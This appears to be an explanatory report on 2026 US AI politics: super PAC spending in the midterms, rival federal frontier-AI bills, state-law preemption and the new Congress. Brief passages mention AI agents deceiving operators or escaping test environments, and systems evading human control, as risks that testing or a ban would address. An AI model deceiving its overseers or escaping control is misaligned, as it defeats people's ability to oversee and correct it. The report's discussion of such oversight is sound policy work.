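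AI groups also disagreed with each other about regulation. In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First's network, which wants stronger safeguards, spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary. He then lost to the Democratic incumbent, and White counted this among the industry's defeats. In Colorado's 8th district, the same network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost. White listed that race as a win for the industry but added that other AI super PACs were probably not celebrating. She called North Carolina's 1st district a mixed result because Leading the Future and the Alliance had both spent there.

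That morning, White still considered four competitive races too close to call, including those in Montana's 1st, Arizona's 1st and California's 34th districts. Adding these three to the nine losses would make the record of Leading the Future's candidates look worse, but White's combined total would be no better as a measure of the Alliance, because she counts the Alliance's own spending as AI money.

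In Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan reported it, most Republicans who received help from either side of the AI fight lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Their similar results suggest that party mattered more, though the candidates on each side may have faced very different districts.

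Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, where the Alliance is not known to have spent anything and Trump won comfortably in 2024. Forstag, Shah and Davis ran in more competitive areas, so their victories need no special explanation.

Tomorrow Together, another group that favoured regulation, did spend in Kansas. In late October it announced $2.5 million of advertising against two Republican senators, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Jon Husted of Ohio, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Both senators lost. The $2.5 million was twice the budget the Alliance had announced on 7 October, but even if all of it had gone to Ohio, it would have been a small fraction of the crypto industry's spending on Husted's behalf.

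The South Carolina race is better evidence that an AI message could hurt a candidate. By Stan's figures, two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham; White puts AI spending on her at nearly $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews evidently thought the connection was damaging enough to repeat. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures around the country.

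The ballot measures are a clearer test of opinion than any of the House races, because voters were deciding only on data centres. They do not show that the same people would reject a candidate over rules for frontier models. AI also did not dominate what voters heard. Semblen estimates that 41 percent of the online advertisements that argued a case raised the economy or the cost of living, the most common issue overall and on both sides. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan quoted it. The results were a blow to the industry's investment, but the evidence does not show that voters were reacting to the industry's position on regulation.

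### The industry's retreat

Leading the Future began losing support before anyone voted. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn $25 million from the network. Tech workers had been pressing him to do so. The Brockmans had paid only half of their promised $50 million by the end of June, so the withdrawal probably meant cancelling the unpaid half rather than taking back money already paid.

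The Alliance's work among tech workers may have contributed to Brockman's decision, which kept about 14 times as much money out of Leading the Future as the Alliance spent in its four House races. But tech workers were organising before the Alliance existed, and its contribution is hard to measure.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. It was an unusual criticism of a strategy that his own company's president had done much to finance. The remark left unclear whether Altman thought the money was failing to elect friendly candidates or making the industry less popular. Companies that accepted the second explanation would have reason to stop spending even if their candidates won.

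*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported five days before the election that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED figures cited by Stan. That was only slightly more than it had spent against Alex Bores in one Manhattan primary.

Brockman's withdrawal does not fully explain this caution. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, so it could have tripled its general-election spending without his second $25 million. The network may have wanted a reserve for the next Congress, or it may have concluded that its support was becoming a liability in close races. Andrews's nickname for Graham would have encouraged that conclusion.

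White told readers that the industry would give a very different account, and the network can report better numbers by counting every race. She looked at 88 House and Senate seats on the November ballot where crypto and AI groups had also spent money in the primaries. The groups got the primary result they wanted in 80 of them. Their record was weaker when measured by spending, since $37.6 million of the $133.8 million they spent went to the losing side.

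Many of those victories required little help. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which raises a group's success rate and may earn it goodwill. Crypto and AI super PACs spent $512,385 supporting Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, one of the Democrats whom activists had asked to disavow Leading the Future. Forecasters rated his seat solidly Democratic, and he won easily enough that news organisations called the race on election night.

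Spending on safe seats can still help a group influence legislation. Gottheimer was co-chairing the House Democrats' commission on AI policy, and his vote counts as much as that of a member who barely won. But a win rate that includes him is little evidence of whether the network can remove someone who opposes it, which a candidate weighing its threats would need to know. The network's best evidence that it could was still the defeat of Bores in June, and he had lost to another supporter of AI safety.

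## Federal AI bills and the new Congress, September to December 2026

A politician who promised to support AI safety regulation in October 2026 could choose from at least six federal plans. These included complete bills, a set of principles and a private negotiation. They ranged from making companies liable for harm to banning artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task). Hashim and Irwin mentioned all six in their survey of 9 October.

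| Plan | Who sets the standards | Who tests or checks | What the government could stop | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar negotiations | Unclear | Unclear; one negotiator favours "independent judges" | Unclear | Unclear; the same negotiator wants to deal with the state "patchwork" |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Commerce Department | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Development, release or internal use of a model, if a catastrophe is imminent | Overrides state rules on frontier model disclosure, audits and incident reports |
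| Cantwell framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Government and independent experts | Release of a model that has not passed an independent audit | Does not address them |
| Beyer-Jacobs plan | A new federal agency | Unclear | Models, through an "emergency switch" | Unclear, but both sponsors dislike the FRONTIER Act's preemption |
| Trahan liability bill | Unclear; liability law usually leaves this to courts | Unclear | Unclear; lawsuits usually bring payment after harm | Unclear |
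| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Congress, through a ban | Unclear | Development of superintelligence | Unclear |

### The Senate negotiations

By early September, Republican Senate leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, were working on a bipartisan safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. LaCasse cites Semafor's report that people with knowledge of the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin judged that a deal was still a long way off.

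Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", which was no more specific than Leading the Future's "sensible guardrails". Cruz was slightly more specific. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), he wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The judges could be auditors with access to a company's records, or experts whose advice the company could ignore. By his remark about state laws, he very likely meant preemption.

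Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. Her absence mattered more after the election, because she was in line to chair the committee in January. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so if the three senators did not pass their bill by then, they would probably need her support to try again.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June draft that Guardrails Action and others had asked Congress to reject, covered teacher training, employment forecasts and data centre cooling as well as frontier models. On 23 July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier model provisions (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It is called the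 Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

Three of the six sponsors were Democrats. The industry group Leading the Future had endorsed one of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and in April the Tech Oversight Project had asked him and other members to disavow its endorsement. He still sponsored the bill, which would make audits of AI companies compulsory. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in the current Congress.

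The bill would divide developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

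Counting development spending would extend the federal requirements to some companies that have lighter duties under the state laws. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in development costs would need a federal audit, even though it falls below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would still avoid the heavier duties under both systems.

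The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. For the biggest developers, this partly answers Scott Wisor's complaint that a company could pass the Illinois audit with a weak framework.

But the bill's definition of good enough is loose. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model will speed up the search for new medicines but has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives. A verifier who compares only averages might approve the model if it would save twenty lives, while one who gives extra weight to avoiding disasters would refuse. Either verifier's estimate of the probability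 would also be little more than a guess.

The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, so it would have a reason to look for a lenient one. Licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly study by Congress's auditors would reduce that danger. But Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

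The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If a verifier concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, for example because a new model can guide amateurs through making a biological weapon, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model, but must first give the company a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.

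The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the decision. This first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

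This procedure would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Commerce secretary refused to act, no other agency could.

The June draft had no emergency orders, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It also gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while the July bill allows 72 hours. But the July bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections, which would have entitled employees to reinstatement and double back pay if a company punished them for reporting a violation.

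The House had done little with the bill by early autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, partly endorsed the bill in October. Many Democrats rejected its preemption, and party leaders resented that Trahan had proposed it without their approval.

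### The Democratic alternatives

Hashim and Irwin wrote that Democrats were putting forward their own plans partly to keep the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bill from gaining support. Cantwell released her plan on 7 October, the day Gold reported on the Guardrails Action letter. It has six principles and no legislative text. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would write safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside experts would test the models continuously.

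An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that national security experts could test whether a model helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon, while an outside organisation could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division makes sense because governments hold weapons information that they cannot safely share with a private auditor.

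The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that companies should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. This is the biggest practical difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which a company could release a dangerous model unless the secretary intervened.

Developers would object to the delay, because the framework sets no time limit for audits, and one that took three months would seriously disrupt a company that releases several models a year. The framework also does not specify penalties, although the aide said they could be civil or criminal. Cantwell's position had become considerably stricter since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill with the Republican senator Todd Young that called only for voluntary testing standards.

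Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed their bill at The Curve, an AI conference. They wanted a new agency, whereas Cantwell would rely on NIST, which has technical staff but little experience enforcing rules against companies. A new agency could have inspectors and legal powers from the start, but would need time to hire people who understand frontier models.

The two Democrats' emergency switch resembles the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, and Guthrie also supported a kill switch, so politicians in both parties were willing to let the government shut down a dangerous model. Such a power works best on models that run on a company's own computers. If a developer has already let the public download a model, a shutdown order cannot remove the copies. Cantwell's framework calls for separate standards for these open models, and those standards would have to prevent the danger before release.

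How much pressure Trahan's liability bill would put on companies depends on what an injured person must prove. A negligence rule would require showing that the developer was careless, which is difficult without access to its records, while strict liability would require showing only that the product caused the harm. Either rule could exist alongside the FRONTIER Act, which leaves generally applicable laws in place.

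Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would go furthest. LaCasse reported in September that Sanders planned to ban companies from developing superintelligence and to pause AI development more broadly. Hashim and Irwin called the ban a radical position that was "nevertheless gaining traction". Supporters of the ban can argue that testing a system after training may be too late if it can already evade human control. But a regulator enforcing the ban would have to decide which training projects were likely to produce superintelligence before anyone had built it. Without a measurable limit, such as an amount of computing power, companies and inspectors would often disagree about which projects were banned.

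### The fight over preemption

The June draft would have overridden every state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects and has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, apply general laws to developers and decide which systems their agencies buy.

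A state might argue from the word "new" that its existing law should survive. But Trahan's office says the clause targets the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently meant to override them. The bill could also affect one of California's new laws from September. LaCasse reports that this law requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations to assess frontier models. Federal preemption would apply if California used that system to impose duties on developers.

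Supporters of preemption say that a federal law without it would only add another set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". Londono cites earlier digital technologies, for which different state rules proved costly and confusing. Scott Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, also preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

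The three state laws on frontier models were still too similar to make this a strong argument, but they could diverge. New York's new office can write further rules, and California and Illinois were setting up separate systems of outside checks. A developer might eventually have to give three groups of auditors access to the same confidential records.

Winning Republican votes is a separate problem. Adam Thierer predicted that there would be no compromise without preemption. For many Republicans, the main attraction of a federal AI law is that it would replace state laws, so they would have little reason to accept a Democratic offer of binding federal rules that left every state law in place.

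The campaign groups replied that weak federal rules must not replace strong state ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and signed the May letter to Trump, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. He could presumably accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough. The June letter that Guardrails Action signed and the September letter to the Senate went further and asked Congress to let states build on any federal standard.

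As written, the FRONTIER Act nearly meets Steinhauser's test for frontier models. Its yearly audit and 72-hour reporting deadline match those in Illinois, and its licensed verifiers would examine more than the Illinois auditors do. Its fines of up to $1 million a day could quickly exceed the state maximums.

The protection would depend on the Commerce Department, where an under secretary appointed by the secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. States could not add stricter requirements, even if the federal ones were weak. State attorneys general could sue companies for breaking the federal rules but could not strengthen those rules or issue an emergency order.

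The preemption clause would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the biggest developers would not need a verifier until at least a year after the department licensed the first one able to take the work. Congress could close this gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal system was running. It could also restore the three-year limit from the June draft, so lawmakers would have to review the federal rules before renewing the ban on state ones. Neither change would satisfy groups that oppose any limit on the states, but both would make the bargain less risky for them.

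### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, but not enough Senate seats to pass most bills alone. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republican votes.

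In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected them to get those votes. The day after the election, he predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with tough standards, compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thought the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that AI companies would soften their opposition to avoid angering the new majority.

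He also argued that members would be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. Spending figures in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) support this. By 6 November, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million on the elections, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. Gage also counts five candidates targeted by the Guardrails Alliance, though its spending is known in only four races. All five lost, partly because of the national swing to Democrats.

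Members also had conflicting evidence about how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent named either as their most important issue. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres by name and let voters call several issues major, while the Siena poll let respondents name any single issue. The results suggest that AI mattered to many voters but was the deciding issue for very few.

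The new majority may not agree on a bill either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), published two days after Hashim's forecast, pointed out that many different types of Democrats had won, with little consensus among them. It predicted that voters in 2028 would judge whether politicians had managed to do anything about AI. A member from a conservative state might support audits but oppose a ban on superintelligence, while a democratic socialist might see audits alone as a concession to the companies.

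Republicans control both chambers until 3 January. Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to force through a bill of their own, such as the FRONTIER Act or a Thune-Klobuchar deal. Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the AI bills would pass in 2026. The election gave Democrats another reason to wait, since they could expect better terms from a Senate with more Democrats.

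Incoming Democratic committee chairs can already prepare investigations by sending letters and asking companies to preserve documents, but they will probably not issue subpoenas until their committees organise early in the new year, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House oversight committee, issued a two-word statement, "Lawyer up", on election night.

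WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lawmakers to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about the staffing and independence of the government's AI standards centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. The answers would help Congress decide whether the government has enough experts to do the testing that Cantwell wants. Before the election, House Democrats were also considering a select committee on AI with subpoena power, an effort led by Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Members of committees that already oversee AI might not want to share their authority.

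One of the first investigations may make it harder to compromise on the FRONTIER Act. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). He accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of a corrupt abuse of power. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would decide whether to shut down a dangerous model. Democrats who distrust him would probably want a more independent agency, as Beyer and Jacobs proposed, or stronger powers for the states.

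It is unclear what Guardrails Action has done since the election, or whether any lawmaker has cited its letter. The bill Hashim forecast would give the coalition a difficult choice. It would contain the binding safety rules progressives wanted, but even its narrower preemption would violate the June letter's principle that states should be free to build on federal law. Some of the coalition's allies might accept that trade. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between state laws.

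President Trump would still have to sign any bill. He had called the warnings about AI a hoax in September, and his administration had spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. Hashim thought the scale of the defeat might lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign a bill he would once have rejected, but admitted that "with Trump, nothing is certain".

If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override him. They could also attach AI rules to a bill he would find harder to veto, such as the yearly defence bill, but he might veto that too. In December 2020 he vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies. Congress overrode that veto with the votes of many Republicans, who had their own reasons to fund the military.
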